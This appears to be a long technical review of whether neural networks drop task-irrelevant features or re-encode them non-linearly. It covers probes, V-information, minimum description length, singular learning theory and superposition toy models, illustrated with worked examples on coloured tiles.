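# Whether neural networks drop unhelpful features or re-encode them in complex non-linear forms

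## What it means for a network to drop a feature or to hide it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, one for each of its units. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

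A feature is a property of the input that the activations may carry, such as the colour of an object or the grammatical number of a noun. Some features are irrelevant to the task. Colour does not help a network tell circles from squares, for example, yet it is present in every image the network receives. Training may remove such a feature, leave it in place, or turn it into a form that simple tools cannot read. One family of arguments predicts removal on the basis of description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. Parameters add to this length, so a network should lose features it does not need rather than keep them in a complicated code. Testing that prediction requires a definition of removal that an experiment can check.

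### Activations, directions and probes

A layer with two units produces two numbers for each input, which fix a point in a plane. A layer with 512 units produces a point in a space with 512 axes. Most research on the inside of networks assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activations for an input x as a sum,

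a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the input and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and length with which the layer encodes it. If the directions are distinct enough, one weighted sum of the activations, compared with a threshold, reads the feature. That is a linear code. In a non-linear code no single weighted sum reads the feature, though a more complex function of the activations does. Directions may also overlap, which lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions; the name for this is superposition.

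Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe, a second classifier that learns to predict the feature from the network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A non-linear probe is typically a small neural network. A feature is decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it with better than chance accuracy.

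Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, so the fair baseline is often the same probe on an untrained network. A powerful probe can also score well by memorising. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and measured how well the probe learned them. Non-linear probes tended to learn the random labels much better than linear ones did.

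### Five things that can happen to a feature

One example is a network that sorts tiles. Each tile is a circle (s = 1) or a square (s = −1), and red (c = 1) or blue (c = −1), with all four kinds equally common. One layer has two units with activations (s, c), so the four kinds of tile sit at the corners of a square, with shape on the horizontal axis and colour on the vertical one. To flag red circles, the output adds the two activations and flags the tile if the sum exceeds 1, which happens only at (1, 1). The task then changes to flagging every circle, and training continues. Colour no longer helps, and five things may happen to it.

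The network may *drop* colour. The activations become (s, 0), so red circles and blue circles land on the same point and no function can separate them. In real data, however, features are correlated, so a probe can partly predict a dropped feature from those the network kept. If 80% of circles were red and 80% of squares blue, a probe could predict colour correctly 80% of the time from shape alone. A feature therefore counts as dropped if no probe tried can decode it better than the kept features predict it.

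The feature may *weaken*. Suppose the activations become (s, 0.1c). A linear probe would still read colour perfectly if nothing else affected the activations, but real activations also vary with size, lighting and other properties. If that variation adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each unit, the change lowers a linear probe's accuracy from about 98% to about 58%. Masip and colleagues call this shrinkage fading, and say that a feature vanishes when its vector reaches length zero. A feature can also become harder to read without shrinking, if another feature's direction turns towards its own.

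The feature may *move* to another linear direction. Suppose the two units trade places, so that the activations are (c, s). A probe trained before the change, with all its weight on the second unit, now responds to shape and gets colour right half the time. A newly trained probe gets colour right every time, so the old probe's failure is weak evidence that the feature was lost. The network's later layers can fail in the same way. If their weights don't change to match the move, the output gets worse even though the layer has lost no information. If they do, the output can stay the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a converse for the last layer. If two networks have identical output scores, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations span the space and the output weights depend on every direction in it.

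Colour may become *hidden*. Suppose the activations are (s, s·c), where s is 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Red tiles are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and blue tiles are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the two colours. A probe that can multiply the two activations still recovers colour, because s times s·c equals c.

How well a linear probe detects this code depends on how the probe is scored. The red tiles and the blue tiles have the same average position, the centre of the square. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for the convex losses probes normally minimise, no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if the class averages are equal. A linear probe fitted in the ordinary way therefore ends with zero weight on both units and gives red and blue even odds.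 Yet a line that separates the corner (1, 1) from the rest, labelling that corner red and everything else blue, is right about three kinds of tile out of four. More generally, a theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that if two equally common classes have different distributions of activations, some linear cut beats chance. A feature can therefore be hidden only in the sense that a linear probe fitted by minimising its loss does no better than a constant guess while a non-linear probe does better, and in practice this is a matter of degree.

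Lastly, colour may become *disconnected*. The activations stay at (s, c), but the output's weight on the second unit falls to zero, so the rule becomes "flag if the first activation exceeds 0". Every probe still reads colour perfectly, but colour no longer affects the output. Disconnection changes the later weights and not the code, so it can accompany weakening, moving or hiding.

A probe cannot detect disconnection, because it is trained separately from the network and its accuracy does not measure what the later layers do. To detect disconnection, researchers change the activations and measure how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from a language model's activations and measured the change in its word predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model used the property.

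Whether a feature looks hidden can depend on the labels a probe is trained to predict, as a network trained on the board game Othello shows. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, then probed it for whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of tiles at every layer, little better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, against about 25% or more on the untrained network, so the probes' own power does not explain the result. Disc colour therefore looked like a hidden feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move,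 and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding the matching direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves as if a disc had been flipped, so the network was using this encoding.

The arithmetic is the same as for the tiles. Here m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m·t = 1. The network encoded m linearly, and colour was hidden only in that it was the product of m and t. A non-linear code for one feature can therefore be a by-product of a linear code for a closely related one, without any separate mechanism for hiding it.

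*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different classification for image networks that learn one task after another. It sorts the recurring patterns in their activations into retained, seemingly deleted, recovered, decodable and lost. A pattern is recovered if a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones restores it. It is decodable if that map fails but a linear classifier can still predict the pattern, and lost if both fail. Since both tests are linear, a pattern in a code like (s, s·c) could count as lost even though it is hidden rather than dropped.

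### Information, and the part of it that a probe can extract

Information theory gives an exact version of "dropped". The entropy H(Z) of a feature Z is the average number of bits needed to state its value: one bit for the colour of a tile. The conditional entropy H(Z | A) is the number of bits still needed by someone who already has the activations A. The difference is the mutual information,

I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A).

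It is zero exactly when the activations and the feature are statistically independent.

Mutual information cannot grow from one layer to the next. Let A be an earlier layer's activations and B a later layer's, computed from A alone. The information that A and B jointly hold about Z equals I(Z; A), because B adds nothing once A is known. The same joint information also equals I(Z; B) plus whatever A adds to B, and that addition is never negative. Hence

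I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; B).

The data-processing inequality implies that once a layer has dropped a feature, no later layer can restore it. This holds only if later layers get all their information about the input through that layer's activations. In a network with connections that skip layers, or a language model that keeps separate activations for each word, a feature missing from one set of activations may survive in another and return in a later layer.

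Mutual information is a poor test for dropping, though, because it can count a feature as fully kept when it has almost vanished. The original, moved and hidden codes all contain one full bit of information about colour. Without scatter, so does the weakened code (s, 0.1c), and so would (s, 0.000001c). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) take this argument further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that a language model gives every sentence its own distinct activations, which is almost certain if the numbers have unlimited precision. One could then in principle work out the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and by this measure the network never drops anything.

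The same paper argues for using the strongest probe available. A probe's average log loss is an upper bound on H(Z | A), so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes, which are less likely to learn the task by themselves. But a search for a hidden feature has to include strong probes, because a weak probe's failure cannot establish that the feature is gone. Since a strong probe may learn the task itself, its success needs a control, such as the untrained network that Li and colleagues used. Finding out what form the encoding takes requires comparing strong and weak probes on the same activations.

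Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure built for that comparison. They begin with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are close to useless to anyone with ordinary means. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f takes the activations and returns a probability for every value of the feature. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves,

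Hᵥ(Z | A) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[A](Z),

and V-information is the improvement that the activations bring over predicting without them:

Iᵥ(A → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | A).

A technical condition requires that predictors in V always have the option of ignoring the activations, which keeps the quantity from falling below zero. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the ordinary mutual information. For the tiles, with V as the set of linear probes, the values are these:

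| Outcome for colour | Activations | Bits for linear probes | Bits for all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (s, c) | 1 | 1 |
| Dropped | (s, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened, with scatter of 0.5 | (s, 0.1c) | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |
| Moved | (c, s) | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | (s, s·c) | 0 | 1 |
| Disconnected | (s, c) | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row for hiding. Moving and disconnection change neither number, so detecting a move takes a probe trained before the move, and detecting a disconnection takes an intervention.

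V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Deciphering a message creates usable information, and a layer that turned (s, s·c) back into (s, c) would raise the linear V-information about colour from zero to one bit while leaving the mutual information unchanged. Alain and Bengio observed this kind of increase in trained classifiers, where the classes became easier to separate linearly from each layer to the next. A feature that is hidden at one layer can therefore be linearly decodable at a later one, so a probe's result may depend on the layer it is applied to.

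"Hidden" therefore means "hidden from V", and a richer V may reveal what a poorer one misses. Lee and Kondor give a reason to rank probes by polynomial degree. They prove that polynomials up to some fixed degree are the only families of scoring functions that have a limited number of adjustable parameters and whose power does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Linear probes have degree one, and a degree-two probe can read colour from the tile code (s, s·c). If a code stored colour only as a product with k − 1 other independent two-valued features, no probe below degree k could read it.

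### Three senses of "unhelpful"

A feature may be unhelpful because it was never useful. If the tile network had flagged all circles from the start, no step of its training would have rewarded a code for colour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built cases like this from a data set of sentence pairs by keeping only the pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could then not help the model with its task, and they later probed for it on other sentences. Arguments from limited resources predict that training builds no code for such a feature, and hiding it would bring no gain. The arguments are less definite about traces of the feature that the random starting weights pass along. Training should remove these only if keeping them uses resources.

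In the tile example, the network already has a code for colour, which is no longer useful. Predictions about what happens to this code depend on what one assumes training optimises. If training favours the network that performs the task with the fewest resources, the old code should disappear. If training changes weights only where a change lowers the loss, setting one output weight to zero is enough for the new task, and the code may remain, disconnected from the output, until something else disturbs it. Under either assumption, the network should not re-encode colour in a more complex form, except by accident.

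A feature that is useful but penalised is a different case. Suppose the network must still flag red circles, but the trainers add a penalty whenever a linear probe can read colour from the layer. The network can't do the task if it drops colour, and it incurs the penalty if it keeps colour in a linear code. The code (s, s·c) avoids both problems, provided the penalty is based on the probe's log loss. The old output rule still works, because red circles are still at (1, 1) and are still the only tiles whose activations sum to more than 1. The only extra computation is in the earlier layers, which must now compute the product s·c. An argument based on computation therefore predicts that the network will drop colour only if this extra computation outweighs colour's benefit to the task. If the penalised feature is also useless, it has no such benefit, and the argument predicts that the network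 will drop it.

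## The description-length argument for dropping unhelpful features

The description-length argument assumes that training tends towards the shortest total description of the network and its data.

### The two-part code

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have n images, x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels, y₁ to yₙ. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She could send each label separately, at log₂ K bits for K equally likely classes. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, this comes to about 199,000 bits. Alternatively, she could train a network on her labelled images, send Bob its parameters θ, and then send only what he needs to correct the network's predictions. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

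L = L(θ) + Σᵢ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the parameters and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A label with probability ½ takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014. The sum is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise, so ordinary training already shortens the second part. The minimum description length principle ranks models by the total.

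### Pricing a weight in bits

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked out L(θ) for a neural network. In the simplest version, Alice rounds each weight to a multiple of a small step t. She and Bob agree to treat the weights as draws from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of a rounded weight w is then roughly t times the height of the curve at w, so its length in bits is

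−log₂ P(w) ≈ log₂(σ√(2π)/t) + (w²/2σ²) log₂ e.

Only the second term depends on the weight's value, so minimising the total length amounts to minimising the loss plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, which was already a standard method. Hinton and van Camp regarded its success as support for a crude form of description-length minimisation.

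However, the formula gives little reason to remove a weight. With σ = 1 and t = 0.01, shrinking a weight from 2 to 0 only shortens its description from about 10.9 bits to about 8.0, because Alice still has to state the zero to two decimal places. Hinton and van Camp called this fixed precision a "terrible waste of bits", since a network may work just as well with some of its weights stated less precisely.

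They therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q with its own mean and spread. Alice uses random bits to draw a precise value from Q, and sends that value using the agreed distribution P. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can rerun the training algorithm, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits Alice used. He has received those bits as an extra message, so Alice subtracts them from the cost. The net length is

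L(w) = the average over Q of log₂[Q(w)/P(w)].

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this "bits-back" argument to work by Wallace in 1990. Under this code, a weight that must be precise needs many bits to describe, while a weight whose value makes no difference can have Q = P and add no bits. Such a weight takes a random value that is usually not zero, so it may still pass a feature on.

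Hinton and van Camp tested the method on peptide molecules, training a network of 521 weights on 105 examples with 128 input numbers each. On 420 test molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average, compared with 0.317 times with ordinary weight decay and 0.967 times with no penalty. But they had to phase in the penalty on the weights. When they applied it in full from the start, training quickly settled on a network that ignored its inputs and always gave the average. That network had the shortest total description of all, which Hinton and van Camp called a serious embarrassment for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. With so few examples, the shortest description left out even features that helped.

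*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later presented another loss function that counts bits, which works with most network designs. It comes with a pruning rule that can drastically reduce the number of weights, so a loss of this kind can identify weights to remove.

### The argument in numbers

The argument for dropping unhelpful features has four steps:

1. Training approximately minimises the total description length.
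2. A network needs parameters to represent a feature, and these lengthen the description of the network.
3. An unhelpful feature does not shorten the description of the labels.
4. Training therefore drops the feature.

If a non-linear code takes more parameters than a linear one, the same reasoning counts against it even more strongly.

Classical theory puts the cost of a parameter at about ½ log₂ n bits. From n examples one can estimate a parameter only to within roughly 1/√n, so Alice gains nothing by stating it more finely. Choosing one of √n values takes log₂ √n bits, which is ½ log₂ n. Suppose that a feature takes 500 parameters and shortens the description of each label by 0.1 bit:

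| Examples | Cost of 500 parameters (bits) | Total saving (bits) | Saving per example needed to break even (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,322 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 4,152 | 10,000 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,983 | 100,000 | 0.005 |

The shortest description leaves the feature out at 10,000 examples and includes it at 100,000. The descriptions with and without the feature are equally long at about 38,000 examples. If a feature doesn't help shorten the encoding of the data, the shortest description leaves it out, however large the data set is.

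The number of bits needed to encode a feature's parameters grows with the logarithm of n, the number of training examples, while the number of bits the feature saves grows in proportion to n. The saving per example needed to justify keeping a feature therefore falls quickly as n grows. At a trillion examples, a feature with 500 parameters would need to save only about a hundred-millionth of a bit per example. For networks with very large training sets, the argument implies that training will remove little besides features that are almost perfectly useless. Few properties of text are that useless to a language model, because it learns to predict all kinds of text.

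The saving also depends on which other features the network has. In the earlier example, where 80% of circles were red and 80% of squares blue, colour predicts shape fairly well but saves nothing for a network that already detects shape perfectly. A feature can therefore be strongly correlated with the label and still be unhelpful. The saving per example is at most the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | R) between the label Y and the feature Z, given the other features R.

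An unhelpful feature does save a little on a finite training set, because any feature will match some of the labels by chance. In the classical theory, fitting these chance matches saves about 0.72 bits per parameter on average. For 500 parameters that is about 361 bits, far less than the 3,322 bits needed to encode them at n = 10,000. Training would therefore still drop a useless feature if it really does minimise the total description length.

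The premise that a feature takes parameters is less certain. A layer can pass on a property of its input without any weights dedicated to it, and removing that property may itself require weights.

### Do networks choose features by total length?

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks select features as an ideal user of the two-part code would. They adapted Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is an unreliable clue to the label. The network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. In one group of images, digits of 5 or higher were red and lower digits were green, and in the other group the colours were reversed.

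In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same group, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. A network that used only colour would need 0.81 bits to encode each label, while one that recognised the digits perfectly would need none. Because colour is much easier to learn, the theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when they have few examples and on the digit's shape when they have many.

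In another experiment, the groups were equally large, which made colour uninformative by itself. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels, so shape alone could be right only 85% of the time and left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. They added a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels, along the right edge of each image. Each group had its own bank of 50 random patterns, so a network that memorised all 100 could tell which group an image came from. Group and colour together determined the label exactly. The theory predicts that networks will rely on shape with intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark once there is enough data to justify learning the patterns.

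Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits it takes to learn each feature. For each one, they shuffled all the other features so that only that feature was informative, then trained networks on growing amounts of this data. They used the extra loss accumulated before the networks mastered the feature as L(θ), and the loss on held-out images from the original task as the number of bits needed to encode each label. They predicted that networks would switch from one feature to another at the data size where the two features' total description lengths cross.

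The researchers then trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the full task at many data sizes. They shuffled each feature across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the data size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour a noisier clue led the networks to switch to shape with less data, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

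This is good evidence that networks trade a feature's difficulty against its usefulness, and that the balance shifts with the amount of data. It is weaker evidence about parameters, because Marty and colleagues measured difficulty by how fast the same kind of network learned each feature separately, and this speed, rather than a count of weights, predicted the switch. The shuffling test also measures reliance on a feature, so it can't distinguish a dropped feature from a disconnected one. After a network switched from colour to shape, colour may have remained perfectly decodable from its activations.

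### Does training minimise description length?

Random labels are a good test of the premise that training minimises total description length, because no code can shorten them by much. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, prove that the probability of any given code saving more than δ + 1 bits on them is at most 2^(−δ). A network that minimised the total length would therefore learn nothing from random labels. Yet under ordinary training, image classifiers can reach 100% accuracy on random training labels, which means they store the labels in their weights without reducing the total length.

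Blier and Ollivier compared this with training that does count the bits. They used a noisy-weight loss to train a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, which can memorise random MNIST labels under ordinary training. With the true labels, about half of the total length was information in the weights. With random labels, the weights ended up with no information, and the total settled at the length needed to send the labels without a network. So the argument's first premise holds for a loss that counts the bits in the weights, but fails for ordinary training in at least this case.

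Weight decay follows from a Gaussian code for the weights, so it might substitute for a fuller count of bits. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested how well it does so in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started with networks that predicted the next symbol perfectly or almost perfectly in six artificial languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. They then continued the optimisation under various penalties to see whether the networks stayed as accurate.

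Abudy and colleagues' description-length penalty counts the bits needed to list a network's units and connections and to write each weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 1117/50,000 takes many even though it is smaller. A penalty on squared weights would instead penalise 1/10 more. Because the description-length penalty changes in jumps, gradient descent cannot minimise it, so they used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks at random and keeps the best.

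When the search could change both the weights and the structure, the networks under the description-length penalty had a test loss at most 2.0% above the theoretical optimum in every language. The largest excess was 21% with L2, 16% with L1 (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) and 39% with no penalty beyond a cap on network size. When the search could change only the weights, the largest excess was 0.8% with description length, 39% with L2, 13% with L1 and 38% with no penalty.

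The description-length penalty also removed structure that the networks did not need. It reduced a hand-built network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 without raising its test loss. It also reduced a network for two kinds of bracket from 579 bits to 327, but that network's test loss rose by 2.0%. These results are close to what the argument predicts, including the removal of slightly useful structure when it took more bits to describe than it saved on the training data.

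Gradient descent, by contrast, moved every network away from its starting solution when Abudy and colleagues ran it on three of the languages with L1, L2 or no penalty. For the language with one kind of bracket, the weights grew from 148 bits to about 4,900, both with L2 and with no penalty. Much of that growth comes from how the weights are encoded, since small gradient steps turn simple fractions into long ones. Even so, gradient descent showed no tendency to keep the encoded weights short. Abudy and colleagues conclude that the advantage of description length does not depend on the optimisation algorithm, but they could run their own penalty only with genetic search. Their results show that L1 and L2 are poor substitutes for that penalty. It remains unknown whether gradient descent would remove unhelpful features under a smoother version of it.

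### Is the number of parameters the right cost?

Even if training did minimise description length, the prediction would depend on the code. Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The figures for 32-bit weights and compressed networks are lower bounds, because they cover the weights alone:

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
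|---|---|---|
| Labels sent without a network | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Noisy weights | 22–24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Under either two-part code, sending the data with a network takes more bits than sending it without one. Taken literally, the argument would therefore imply that training drops every feature, including those the task requires. The noisy-weight code avoids this result, but the networks that did best under it classified CIFAR-10 images much less accurately than ordinary networks do.

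The prequential code is far shorter because Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends a few labels uncompressed, and both train the network on them. She then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels in fewer bits. They retrain the network on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label and the trained network.

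Under this code, a feature increases the description length by the extra loss the network incurs while learning to use it, which Marty and colleagues measured. The number of weights that carry the feature has no direct effect, so a feature that never changes the predictions adds nothing to the length.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call two-part codes generally suboptimal and study the prequential code length of the labels minus their code length under the final network. They prove that, if training is deterministic, this difference is on average at least H(θ | X), the entropy of the trained weights when the inputs stay fixed and the labels vary. Any aspect of the weights that doesn't depend on the labels adds nothing to this entropy. For example, the tile network's colour weights would add no bits to it if training left them unchanged under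 every labelling.

The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer for them from the weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly, so they tested its practical consequence. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the difference in description length correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. This supports using that difference to measure a whole network's complexity, but it is little evidence of how much description length a single feature adds.

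The figure of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter is also doubtful for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier point out that it depends on several assumptions that deep networks usually violate. One is that different parameter values always give different predictions, but many settings of a neural network's weights can give exactly the same ones.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such models, replaces the parameter count with a quantity called the learning coefficient, λ. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use the theory to construct a two-part code in which Alice describes the network's predictions without specifying the exact weights. She gives shorter descriptions to predictions that many weight settings produce. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose predictions come within a small error ε of the target, then V(ε) shrinks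 roughly as ε^λ. Alice needs an error of about 1/n, so the leading term of the description length is λ log₂ n. For a model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ = d/2, which gives the classical term, (d/2) log₂ n. Redundancy lowers λ and therefore reduces this term.

For example, suppose colour reaches the output through a weight u followed by a weight v, so that only the product uv matters. If colour is useless, the best product is zero, and the loss rises in proportion to (uv)². The learning coefficient is then ½ rather than 1, so the pair adds only as much to the leading term of the description length as one ordinary parameter. The same correction could reverse the result of the worked example. If the feature's 500 parameters added 50 to λ rather than 250, they would add about 664 bits to the description length at n = 10,000, and a saving of 1,000 bits would justify keeping the feature.

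Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values. The measurements apply to whole networks, so it is unknown how much a particular feature adds to λ in a large model.

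The greater difficulty for an unhelpful feature is that this code and the prequential code both depend only on predictions. A tile network that has dropped colour, with activations (s, 0), flags the same tiles as one that has kept (s, c) and set the output weight on c to zero. If their predictions also match throughout training, each code gives both networks the same length. Minimising that length would stop colour from affecting the output but would not favour removing it from the activations.

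## How limited width makes a network ignore some features and overlap others

A feature that doesn't lengthen a network's description can still do harm by taking up space that other features need. A layer with m units has only m dimensions, but images and text have far more than m properties worth recording. When two features share a dimension, each interferes with reading the other. Limited width therefore creates pressure to remove useless features from the activations, regardless of how many bits it takes to describe their parameters.

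### A toy model with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this competition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. A weight matrix W compresses the list into m activations, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, then tries to restore the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix gives the direction in which the layer stores feature i. The column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

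Each feature has an importance Iᵢ, which multiplies its squared error in the loss, and a probability p of being active. Its strength is a random number between 0 and 1 when it is active, and 0 otherwise. Features with a low p are called sparse. Many features of text are sparse, since few sentences mention any particular person. The colour of a tile is not sparse, because every tile has one.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network stored only the top five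 features at every level of sparsity, because only a non-linear function can filter out the interference that overlapping features cause.

In this model, the network therefore either ignores each feature, gives it a dimension of its own, or stores it in superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each image contains a cat with strength x₁ and a boat with strength x₂, each independently with probability p. Cats have importance 1 and boats have importance I.

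The network can ignore boats by setting W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces x₁ exactly, and its best guess for x₂ is always the average, p/2. The average squared error of that guess is the variance of x₂, so the loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4).

Alternatively, the network can store cats and boats in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The single activation is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the image contains only a cat or only a boat, both outputs are exactly right. If it contains both, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of that smaller strength averages 1/6, and both objects appear with probability p², so the loss is

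(1 + I)p²/6.

Overlap beats ignoring boats when I is greater than 2p/(4 − 5p), provided that p is below 4/5. The network can also ignore cats and give boats the whole dimension, which is the best choice if boats are important enough. Comparing the three losses gives the phase diagram, a map of which solution is best for each combination of importance and sparsity:

| Probability p that a feature is active | Ignore boats if I is below | Overlap if I is between | Ignore cats if I is above |
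|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 198 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.057 and 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 and 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 1.5 | 1.5 |

The region of overlap narrows as p rises and closes at p = 4/7, where I = 1. Above that probability, the network uses the dimension for the more important feature and ignores the other. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many points on this map, with importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 0.01 to 1. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, with fairly sharp boundaries.

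The boundaries are not perfectly sharp because the best weights can lie between these three solutions. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases and found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly as sparsity changes. He also found a fourth solution for features that are important and often active. Both weights are then about 0.71 with the same sign, so the activation is a blend of cat and boat.

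If boats are useless, I = 0 and ignoring them adds nothing to the loss. Any overlap increases the loss, because boats disturb the reading of cats. Suppose the network starts with boats at weight −w, where w is between 0 and 1, and cats at weight 1. With zero bias, the loss is p²(w²/3 − w³/6), which rises with w throughout this range. Gradient descent therefore shrinks w towards zero. The network drops the useless feature, since moving boats into a more complicated code would not lower the loss.

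This pressure is weak for rare features. The slope of the loss is proportional to p², the probability that a cat and a boat appear together, so it is a hundred times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.1. Rare features also need little importance to be kept. In the table, at p = 0.01, the activation represents boats even when they are only 1/200 as important as cats. The description-length argument led to a similar result for large data sets.

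The pressure also depends entirely on the shortage of dimensions. If we add a second unit, the network can store cats along (1, 0) and boats along (0, w). Boats then no longer interfere with cats, so with I = 0 the loss is zero for every value of w. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change w, and any trace of boats left by the random starting weights stays unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks it. The toy model predicts that a network will drop a useless feature that interferes with a useful one, but not that a network with spare dimensions will do so.

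### How a network divides its capacity

With more features, the competition is easier to follow if one knows how much of a dimension each feature occupies. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

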